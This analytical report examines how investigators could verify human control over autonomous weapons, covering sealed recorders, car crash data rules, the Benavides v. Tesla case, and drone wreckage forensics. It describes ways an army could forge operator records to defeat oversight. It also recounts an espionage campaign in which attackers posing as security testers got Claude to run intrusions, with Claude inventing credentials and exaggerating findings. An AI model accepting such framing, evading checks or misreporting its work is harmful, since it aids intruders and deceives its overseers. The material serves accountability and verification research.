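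For munitions, a stock count could show which records should exist. Suppose an army registers 500 loitering munitions in January, and inspectors count 380 in June. To explain the missing 120, the army produces 104 attack records and nine crash reports, which leaves seven unexplained. If the inspectors have good reason to believe they have seen every relevant file, they can call the account incomplete. If other files may be on a server they have not searched, they should report that they don't know whether it is complete. Even if the army had explained all 120, its account would be complete only for the 500 registered munitions, not for any others it owned.

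Oswal and Cadeddu describe the same limit for AI agents. Identification, authorisation and logging systems all depend on the agent presenting itself, so they miss any agent that doesn't. They therefore recommend checking several sources, such as program code, running software and issued credentials, for disagreements. An investigator could similarly compare the weapons register with factory output, warhead purchases and serial numbers on wreckage.

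Gubrud and Altmann propose dealing with unregistered weapons outside the recording scheme, through measures including inspections, national intelligence and forensic investigation of suspicious incidents. Altmann adds witnesses and internet searches. These measures might expose a secret fleet, but auditors cannot calculate the chance of that from the number of records they audit. Gubrud therefore seems too confident in claiming that the ability to investigate suspected attacks should be a sufficient deterrent.

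### False records with valid hashes

A hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody sealed it, but not that the file was accurate in the first place. If an army films an actor pressing buttons and feeds the footage to the recorder during an autonomous attack, the glass box will hash the false record just as it would a real one. Inspectors may fully understand the glass box because its design is public, but they also need to know that its data came from the real camera and console.

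The scheme does limit when the army can stage a record. Once the glass box has sealed the file and the treaty body has copied the hash, the army can no longer invent an operator in response to an accusation. It must have the false footage ready when it attacks, unless it can tamper with the glass box before the next download.

Staging may also deprive the army of some of the benefits of autonomy. According to Grünwald and Kehl, two decisive military advantages of autonomous weapons are that they need no communication link to a base and that they react faster. A drone that returns with its glass box must have a console identifier on board, timestamped before the firing. If the clocks and boxes are sound, the army can't fabricate this for a drone that is out of contact, so it has to keep the radio link working and gives up the first advantage.

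It can still keep much of the speed. A program in the control station could watch the drone's video, recognise a truck and send an attack command in the same form as a human operator's. The drone's record and the times would be genuine. Only the console's record would need to be faked, with footage of hands that appeared to press the right keys at the right moments. Such an attack is autonomous because no person chose the truck, even though the drone obeyed an external command.

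Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, but they think the videos, identity codes and physical keys together can make the evidence hard to forge. Examiners with hundreds of records could look for the same hand movements in different attacks, or for commands that always came four tenths of a second after a target appeared. A real operator who approved every target without looking would pass these tests, because the records would be genuine even though the control was poor.

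The people who write the program and prepare the footage might also reveal the staging, as with a secret autonomous mode. Staging faces fewer technical obstacles with a loitering munition, because the control station computes both hashes and no glass box comes back. It is therefore easiest for the weapons on which the scheme already has the least evidence. Altmann leaves cheating and possible countermeasures for systematic study.

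### Criticism and trials

Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 design an initial conceptual sketch. In 2024, Altmann still listed most of the engineering as unfinished. He thought researchers could test the glass boxes, hash programs and communication with the treaty body in simulations, but would need the cooperation of states for later hardware tests. He also wanted researchers to investigate how to include automatic close-in defences, which a treaty might permit. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype of the scheme or a trial on a weapon.

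Much of the technology already exists. Altmann notes that armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and that hashing software is widely used. But no one has shown that the whole arrangement would work with jammed links, inaccurate clocks, damaged recorders and an owner who wants to defeat it.

Grünwald and Kehl raise a different objection, that the scheme is insufficient on its own for conventional arms control because it concerns how armies use weapons. States also need confidence about what their rivals are developing, buying and stockpiling, before a treaty takes effect and while it lasts. A government could not learn from even a perfect set of last year's records whether its neighbour had 10,000 autonomous drones in storage for the first day of a war. They think the scheme could be useful as part of a wider regime.

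Gubrud and Altmann also propose combining the recorders with inspections, transparency measures and forensic investigation. They consider this combination sufficient to verify a ban on fully autonomous weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, though they concede that strategic weapons may need stronger measures. Without a trial, their judgement is hard to accept even for non-strategic weapons, because a small drone can easily go unregistered.

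The measures that states debated in Geneva in 2026 would not have created a body to collect the hashes. Altmann suggests that states start more modestly, by using sealed records as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would keep the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. This could not force an army to deposit the hash of an incriminating record, but an army that had deposited its hashes before an accusation could open the file and show that it had not invented the evidence afterwards.

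## Records held by the maker: automated cars and AI agents

Nobody appears to have tried sealed records on a weapon, but investigators already use data from cars to work out whether a driver or a program was in control. Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can also see much of what their customers' agents do. In both fields, the company that built the system usually holds the best evidence, and outsiders need its help or a court order to get it.

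### What an automated car must record

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. According to a United Nations treaty list, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, not including the United States.

The January 2023 text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires every car with such a system to carry a recorder. The recorder logs when the driver turns the system on and when it goes off, and distinguishes between a driver who used the off switch and one who overrode the system with the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. It also logs each demand that the driver take over, with the reason, as well as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures and any moment when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's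 input.

Each entry carries a date and a time accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version installed at the time. If several events share a time, the record has to show their order. Suppose a car signalled the driver to take over at 14:02:31, the driver overrode the software by steering at 14:02:40, and the car crashed at 14:02:41. An outsider would learn that the software was driving until about a second before the impact, and that the signal came about nine seconds before the driver steered. The required entries include no images, so they would not show whether the obstacle was visible when the driver looked up.

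The entries have to survive an impact as severe as those in UN crash tests, and investigators must be able to read them even if the car has lost its main power supply. They can read them through the standard diagnostic port, following instructions the manufacturer must provide. Access to the data depends on national law. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. UN experts have considered requiring room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

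The automated system cannot start unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails on the road, the system must prompt the driver to take over. This rule is easier to impose on a car, which can hand over to its driver or stop, than on a drone, which the rule would disarm whenever its recorder broke. The regulation is weaker on tampering. It calls for "adequate protection" against manipulation but, unlike the sealed-record scheme, does not have an outside body keep hashes of the records.

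According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the recorder is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. The experts accepted that others might use the data to settle liability, but did not make this a primary goal.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for fully self-driving cars, and these rules also require a recorder. An April 2026 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would require the recorder to store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. However, the Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, and a United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives states six months to object to it, so the regulation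 is not yet in force.

### Thirty seconds before the crash

The United States relies on companies to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, names the manufacturers and operators that must report them. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

The rules distinguish automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task at least in some conditions, from "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Crashes are covered if either kind of system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report such a crash within five days of learning of it if the crash killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist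 or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and companies must send monthly reports of many less serious crashes, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

If companies had to report only the automation that was active at impact, the reports would miss every crash in which the software disengaged at the last moment. NHTSA investigators found in 2022 that in 16 crashes between Teslas and emergency or road maintenance vehicles, the software had aborted control on average less than one second before the first impact. A driver can do very little in a second, so recording those cars as driven by a human would be misleading.

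At 100 kilometres an hour, however, a car covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so the rule also catches crashes in which the driver had resumed control well before the impact. NHTSA even counts a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on but the car did not activate it. The agency has accepted many false alarms to miss fewer relevant crashes, which is reasonable for a rule that only triggers a report. "Engaged" in the crash data therefore does not establish that the software was driving, still less that it caused the crash.

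Investigators of drone attacks would need to examine a similar window of time. If they looked only at the last second, an army could have an operator send a token command just before impact and describe an autonomous attack as human-controlled.

The American data also depend heavily on what the maker knows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars send their makers detailed data almost immediately, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company with good data can therefore appear to have more crashes than one with poor data. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including two that an outsider would want when judging a particular crash, namely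 the narrative and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Claims Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

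Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. McGee admitted that he had been distracted, so the plaintiffs needed to show what the software had been doing at the time. The best evidence was a "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data that the car had saved around the time of the impact. Tesla said for years that it did not have this data.

The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and found the evidence they needed. The car had sent a snapshot of data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the data on its servers and denied hiding it on purpose.

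The data helped both sides. Autopilot had been steering, and the plaintiffs' expert found no sign that it had warned McGee to take over as the road ended. But McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control and prevented it from braking. A record that said only "Autopilot on" would therefore have been accurate but would have left out McGee's control of the speed. Under Regulation 157, pressing the accelerator that hard would have triggered a demand to take over, and the recorder would have stored the demand and the reason for it.

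In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

The verdict depended on the car's design as well as on who was in control at the moment of the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defective design. One was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and the other was that the car did too little to keep them attentive. The record was useful for both theories, but the jury still had to divide the blame between the design and the driver, who had been looking for his phone.

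It is harder to tell whether the missing data made the jury harsher. Marquette's commentary mentions suggestions that data was deleted when it discusses the punitive damages. Koopman and Nelson, two experts on vehicle data and safety, put more weight on the design and on Tesla's marketing. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), neither suggested that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury.

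Tesla asked for a new trial, objecting that the plaintiffs had told the jury about unrelated crashes. It also argued that a reckless driver's crash did not prove that the company had recklessly disregarded human life, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the outcome. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla then had no options left in the trial court. Observers expected an appeal.

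### The espionage campaign of 2025

Disputes about AI agents concern longer operations, in which a person may step in several times. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, was using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and in November published a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

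People chose the target organisations and built a framework that broke each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

In the full report, Anthropic puts the AI's share at 80 to 90 per cent "of all tactical work". In a shorter announcement with the same title, it puts the share at 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, with people needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The two measures differ because a campaign includes choosing the targets and building the framework, which hardly count as tactical work.

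Anthropic derives the share from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but does not show the calculation. An analyst could measure it in several ways:

| What the analyst counts | The AI's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | About 99.9 per cent | An invented campaign with 5,000 requests by the AI and five human decisions |
| Working time | 86 to 99 per cent | Anthropic's example of an intrusion, with one to four hours for Claude and two to ten minutes for the operator |
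| Approvals to escalate | Close to zero | People approved the move to active attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take |

It might be better to weight each task by the time a skilled person would have needed for it, since an hour of Claude's work is not equivalent to an hour of an operator's. Two analysts could independently label a sample of tasks from the logs as done by the AI or by a person, then use those weights to calculate the percentage of the work the AI did. If they often disagreed about the labels, the percentage would not mean much.

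The approvals matter more than the percentage for judging human control. The operators were involved at a few important points and uninvolved for hours in between. They had chosen which company to attack, but Claude often chose which of the company's databases and accounts to target. This is closer to a drone that picks its own targets within an approved group than to terminal guidance.

Nobody can type and review several requests a second for long, so people cannot have approved each one or supervised the AI closely. But an ordinary script can also send requests at that speed, and people wrote the framework that organised them, so the tempo doesn't establish how much of the judgement came from the AI.

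Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If an attacker spent an afternoon reading stolen files or checking passwords by hand, Anthropic's records might show only a pause. Claude sometimes invented credentials and exaggerated its discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results carefully and probably did a good deal of such work. Any work they did outside Claude would make the AI's share look larger than it was.

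Outside experts had much less evidence to work with. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims but supplied no verifiable evidence about the threat. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file hashes and similar traces), which defenders could use to look for the same intruders in their own networks. Those indicators might have confirmed that the attacks took place, but an outsider could check the 80 to 90 per cent figure only with the logs of what the operators asked and what Claude did.

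The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack speed given in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, so the argument from speed still holds. But the first figure was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand, and no outsider had the logs to show the error.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. A striking account of Claude's abilities advertises the product, and the report also recommends AI for cyber defence. But admitting that spies had fooled Claude for long enough to break into real organisations was embarrassing. Anthropic was not accused of the attack, and it did not need the attackers' cooperation to keep its records. An army that runs its targeting software on its own computers leaves no such records with another company.

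### How a battlefield differs

The plaintiffs in Benavides could use a court to demand evidence from a company with property and customers in the country. The verdict still came more than six years after the crash. The International Court of Justice could not force a government accused over a drone strike to hand over its records. The outside experts who doubted Anthropic's figure had no court order and had to work with what the company chose to publish.

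The court's powers might not have been enough if the car's computer had burned. Tesla had the snapshot, and the plaintiffs had the computer, whose memory contradicted the company's account. Having two copies held by different parties is very useful to an investigator, even if one is only a trace of the other. A loitering munition usually destroys its computer when it explodes. If it fails to explode, the first people to reach it may be enemy soldiers, who have their own interest in what an investigation finds.

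A common format would have saved the plaintiffs much trouble. Regulation 157 lets an investigator read the recorder of any approved car through a standard port, whereas it took a specialist to find Tesla's snapshot. No treaty sets a format for drone records. Armies may also encrypt them, with good reason, since an enemy could read an easily accessible record as well as an investigator could.

Finally, the plaintiffs found an expert who did not work for Tesla and already knew its computers. This was possible partly because anyone with enough money and patience can buy a Tesla and take it apart. Few independent experts can buy a military drone to practise on. The engineers with the most experience of a drone's software are likely to work for the army that flies it, or for the opposing army if it has recovered enough drones intact.

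## Wreckage and battlefield observation

Armies at war recover each other's drones and can open them without the owner's permission. An examiner can then copy a recovered drone's software, which few states would let a treaty inspector do.

### What a downed drone contains

The radio parts show whether anyone could have commanded the drone in flight. If a pilot steers by the drone's camera, the drone needs a transmitter to send the video, a receiver to take the commands, and antennas for both. Satellite navigation needs an antenna too, so an examiner has to work out what each one was for. Some drones use the mobile phone network instead, through a modem and a SIM card. Others send video and receive commands through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind them, so they need no radio link.

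The processor in a wrecked drone limits what the drone could have done by itself. Examiners have found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run a neural network on live video, in several types of Russian weapon. Finding the processor doesn't show what the weapon used it for, and an inspection has the same limitation.

The memory can be much more informative. *Drone forensics* (Mistry and Sanghvi, 2021) lists flight routes, take-off and landing places, images and video among the data investigators can recover from a drone's storage and logs. Common open-source autopilots also log the control signals they receive and each change of flight mode. If a log showed the pilot's last input at 14:16, a switch to a mode called "search" a few seconds later, and a dive at 14:20, it would establish the configuration and be strong evidence of autonomous use.

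The memory may also contain the network that recognises targets and a list of the kinds of object it can distinguish. Examiners can show the network photographs of tanks, ambulances and fuel lorries to see how it classifies them. If the whole program still runs, they can test its capability directly by feeding it recorded flight video and checking whether it starts a dive without a command.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have automated part of this work with FIRA, a tool that investigates drone crashes without needing the source code. It also analyses how the drone's AI model behaves to detect hidden triggers planted through the training data. In tests on several types of drone, FIRA distinguished cyberattacks from mechanical and environmental failures. Explaining a crash is a different task from establishing who chose the drone's target, but the search for hidden triggers suggests that examiners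 can learn something useful from a network's behaviour.

An exploding warhead destroys most of this evidence. The drones that reach a laboratory intact are mostly ones that crashed, failed to detonate or were brought down by air defences, so the best evidence tends to come from drones that killed nobody. To use that evidence to explain a deadly strike, examiners must show that the exploded drone was of the same type and that its crew had set it up in the same way. They can establish the type by matching fragments, but not the settings. Even an intact drone may lack a record of its last few seconds, because its computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power fails and may not have copied those seconds to storage.

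Encryption can make an undamaged memory chip useless to anyone without the key, and some military drones have self-destruct devices. Kallenborn points out that examiners may have a reference copy of a commercial drone's known parts and software, but they have none for military drones. Even away from the front, investigators have often struggled to tell whether a drone incident at public infrastructure was benign, accidental or malicious, because they had too little evidence or no suspect, according to *Built To Fall* (2026), DFRWS's announcement of a digital forensics workshop.

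Whoever holds the wreck could also tamper with it. An army that wanted to accuse its enemy of autonomous attacks could unscrew an antenna or add a file to the memory. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, thinks material that armed forces collect could be valuable for prosecuting serious crimes, despite various legal and practical problems. The finders can take some simple precautions, such as photographing the wreck where it fell, copying the memory before doing anything else, and giving the copy's hash to an outside body the same day. The hash would expose only later tampering with the data.

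### The case for checking afterwards

Kallenborn nevertheless thinks that much of the verification could be done by examining wreckage. He argues that a simple autonomous weapon requires so little that hobbyists have built sentry turrets that fire paintballs without a human gunner. The controls on special materials and equipment that help against nuclear weapons would therefore miss most builders. But when armies use drones in large numbers, many of them come down. Investigators would examine these during or after the fighting, and other states would respond to violations with sanctions or other punishments. He hopes this would encourage norms of responsible use and deter the most egregious violations, though he does not expect it to stop autonomous attacks altogether.

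His essay is based on *Sherlock Drone*, a RUSI Journal article in which Kallenborn and Plichta present drone forensics as an emerging method for national security, law enforcement and global security. Police examine a drone mainly to find out who flew it and from where, while armies want to learn how to defeat future drones. An arms control investigator would use the same techniques to determine whether a person was controlling the drone at all.

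Kallenborn recommends research to determine whether a given weapon can operate autonomously. That would address capability, though he mainly argues that arms controllers should concentrate on use. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a particular artefact is a fully autonomous weapon, so two laboratories could agree on how a drone is built and still classify it differently.

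He would supplement the wreckage with other evidence, such as intercepted orders or discussions of plans to use lethal autonomy. An order to launch with automatic targeting switched on would be better evidence of how the weapon was configured than any recovered component. But the state that intercepted the order might keep it secret.

### How far a clue moves the odds

If examiners find no log that settles the matter, they have to combine weaker clues. Bayes' theorem is easier to use for this when it is written in odds:

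new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the attack was autonomous ÷ chance of the clue if it was not)

Suppose an investigator thinks an attack is 20 per cent likely to have been autonomous, which means odds of 1 to 4. All figures in this example are invented. An AI processor is present in 95 per cent of drones that attack autonomously, but also in 60 per cent of the others, which use it for navigation or terminal guidance. Finding one multiplies the odds by 95/60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability to only about 28 per cent. If the drone has no AI processor, the odds fall by a factor of eight, to a probability of about 3 per cent.

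| What examiners find | Chance if autonomous | Chance if not | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI processor | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| No AI processor | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3% |
| No receiver, drone intact | 70% | 5% | 14 | 78% |
| A receiver | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 7% |
| No receiver, drone badly burned | 82% | 43% | 1.9 | 32% |

Kallenborn takes the same view of processors but gives no numbers. He considers the presence of an AI chip inconclusive, but its absence strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. The exceptions are drones that run a simple neural network slowly on an ordinary processor and drones that receive their targets from another computer.

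The share of human-commanded drones that carry AI processors is unknown, but such processors certainly have other uses. Ukrainian intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, found nine Nvidia entries there in November, covering attack drones, the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile and Zala reconnaissance drones. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says the Jetson Orin found in the missile "may indicate" the use of AI, and the part alone can support little more than that. On this evidence, the missile might be able to choose a target, but nothing is known about how it was configured or used. Nvidia has said that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups and does not design them for military purposes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia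 allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

A missing receiver is far stronger evidence, provided that examiners have also ruled out a modem and an optical fibre. In the example, it raises the probability to 78 per cent. The remaining doubt comes from drones that fly to fixed coordinates and need no command link. In a burned wreck, a missing receiver is much weaker evidence, because the examiner can't tell a drone that had no receiver from one whose receiver melted. The last row of the table assumes that fire leaves no recognisable trace of a receiver in 40 per cent of the drones that had one.

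To raise the probability of an autonomous attack from 20 to 95 per cent, an investigator needs evidence 76 times as likely from an autonomous attack as from any other. Multiplying the ratios for separate clues gives the right answer only if the clues are independent. Suppose a drone has no receiver, so the main alternative explanation is that it flew to fixed coordinates, and the examiner then finds an AI processor. If only 20 per cent of drones that fly to fixed coordinates have one, the discovery raises the probability of an autonomous attack from 78 to 94 per cent. But if most of those drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, perhaps 80 per cent have an AI processor, and the probability rises only to 81 per cent. Ten wrecks from one production batch are also not ten independent clues, because they all lack a receiver for the same reason.

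### Clues from behaviour

Witnesses, cameras and radio monitors may record how a drone behaved even if no wreckage survives. A chemical weapon can leave traces in the soil, but a computer's choice of target leaves none outside the computer's memory and any data it transmitted. Observers have to infer that choice from the timing of the drones' actions, how many there were and their radio signals.

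A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, and longer to recognise a vehicle and decide to attack it. Suppose an armoured vehicle drives out of a barn and a circling drone turns towards it 0.15 seconds later. No operator could have seen the vehicle through the drone's camera and steered that quickly. But the operator may have seen it through another drone and ordered the turn a moment earlier, or may have chosen the vehicle before it entered the barn and left the drone to steer itself to the target (terminal guidance). Fast reactions would be much stronger evidence of autonomy if observers recorded them in many attacks on vehicles that nobody could have seen in advance. A slow reaction is weak evidence of human control, because a programmer can add a delay.

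The number of drones is informative only when combined with the timing of their attacks. If thirty drones circle automatically and one operator needs 20 seconds to choose a target for each, that operator can command all thirty dives in ten minutes. If all thirty dive within ten seconds, one operator can't have chosen the targets individually during the attack. Humans could still have directed it if thirty operators were on duty, or if somebody had assigned the targets or routes before launch. Fixed routes are unlikely if some of the drones switch to other vehicles mid-attack.

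An attack that continues through jamming suggests that no human was controlling the weapon, but there are other possible explanations. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes the V2U as essentially impossible to jam, but compares it with fibre-optic drones, which also resist jamming and have human pilots. Terminal guidance and flight to fixed coordinates also work without a control link. The jammer may also have covered the wrong frequencies.

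Radio silence from the drone is a better clue. An operator who picks a target through the drone's camera needs the video, which the drone has to transmit by radio unless it is connected by a fibre-optic cable. If monitors detected no transmission all the way to the target, either nobody was watching through the camera or the monitors missed the signal. A human could still have chosen the target before launch, or followed the attack from another drone and sent a command that the silent drone only had to receive. Detecting a transmission doesn't establish human control, because a crew may watch an autonomous attack just to see whether it succeeds.

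### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack takes up a few sentences in a 548-page report. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which Government of National Accord forces, with Turkish support, drove back the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, and described the drones as remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions.

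The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 carried out any particular attack. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a capability. A drone that does not require a data link may still have one, and a person may use that link to choose the target. According to a press article reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, an operator can fly the Kargu-2 manually or let it steer itself by machine vision.

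The panel was investigating breaches of the arms embargo, so it mainly had to show that the weapon had reached Libya. It listed the transfer as identified on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible. The two paragraphs about the fighting give no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and they mention no flight log, recovered software or radio recording. The jamming they describe came from a Turkish-made system used by the same side as the Kargu-2, so it isn't evidence that the drones had to attack without a link to an operator.

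It is also unclear whether the Kargu-2 killed anybody. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the panel did not specify this, while Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the panel implied that soldiers probably died. The article in the ICRC's casebook quotes the phrase "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's forces. But in the panel's text, the phrase apparently refers to lost Pantsir air-defence systems, because it directly follows a mention of them and the rest of the sentence is about how crews operated their sensors.

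Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industries, denied the reported use. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously at all, if the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* is accurate. That is hard to reconcile with STM's statements, reported in The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, that the Kargu uses machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets, and that 20 of the drones can work together. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities in its marketing and, after the UN report, a political reason to play them down.

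UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* opens by declaring that the age of autonomous warfare has arrived, then adds, "Or so it would seem." That caution was justified, because the panel's account does not establish that the drones were used autonomously on any occasion. Together with STM's description, the account makes it plausible that they could attack autonomously. The panel also wrote that they "were programmed" to attack without a link, but it did not explain how it knew. Its account contains nothing about the quality of any human approval.

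### The V2U

Ukrainian examiners had more evidence when they opened the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets autonomously. Its Chinese minicomputer, a Leetop A203, is built around a Jetson Orin. An analyst who agreed with the title of the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published a week earlier, would have started out thinking it unlikely that the V2U could select targets autonomously.

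The published findings cover the V2U's construction, electronics and suppliers. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* infers from the camera and Jetson computer that the drone could have computer vision, and notes that Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers. The drone has a single satellite navigation module, perhaps because its designers expected Ukrainian jamming. United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* says that the drone navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, but Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes this only as a presumption. If the presumption is correct, at least part of the V2U's computing power could be for navigation rather than targeting.

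The V2U also contained a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. According to dev.ua, Ukrainian intelligence found that a pilot could use the modem to fly the drone through its camera. With the table's invented figures, finding a receiver would cut the probability of an autonomous attack to 7 per cent. That probability would be a poor guide for the V2U, because its designers seem to have intended it to work with or without a pilot. The figures are averages over many kinds of drone, so an examiner who knows the model should use figures for that model.

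The SIM card could also provide evidence of how the drone was used. A mobile operator can record when a card connects and how much data it exchanges, and Russia does not control a Ukrainian operator's records. Live video takes a lot of data, so if a V2U's card sent almost nothing in the five minutes before impact, its crew was probably not choosing a target through that link. Investigators would have to match the card to the strike, which they could do only if they recovered the card or knew its number.

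The solid-state drive in United24 Media's parts list could hold flight logs and model files, but the public findings are about hardware. Along with statements from Ukrainian intelligence, these findings support the claim that the V2U can target automatically. They don't establish that a crew switched on automatic targeting for a particular flight, or that a V2U attacked anything on its own.

### The Molniya attacks of 2026

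The Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone, has provided better evidence. Ukrainian units near Zaporizhzhia shot down AI-equipped versions for the first time in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Russian crews typically launched up to ten, few enough for human pilots to fly.

On 1 July, InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026) relayed a report from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had attacked a Ukrainian site. He said examiners had earlier found identical solutions in the V2U. If he meant the missing antenna as well, Russia has built V2Us both with and without a command link, so examiners can't assume that one V2U is built like another. Two days later, Zakharchenko's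 *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that the new Molniyas might escape conventional drone detectors. Many of those detectors work by picking up radio signals.

On 6 July one of these drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials believe the drone was fully autonomous. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained unencrypted Jetson Orin computers, so the experts could view the stored terrain images and read the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

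The missing antennas and the radio silence are largely the same evidence, since a drone without an antenna can hardly transmit. But air defence crews observed the silence while the drones were in the air, which makes it much less likely that somebody removed antennas from the wreckage. This check is useful because all the examiners were on the Ukrainian side. Fire is a poor explanation for the missing parts, since some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

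Together these findings come close to ruling out a human pilot, but the drones could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. A drone doing that would not need to recognise propane tanks, so the experts' reading of the code makes a strong case for capability. Independent examiners would need a copy of the code to confirm that reading.

The configuration is also fairly well established, because these drones had no evident means of taking commands in flight. An examiner would still want to check the settings, since a crew might have been able to turn off target recognition and send the drone to a point on the map. With an intact drone, the examiner could test whether the program identified the tanks in video of an approach to the petrol station.

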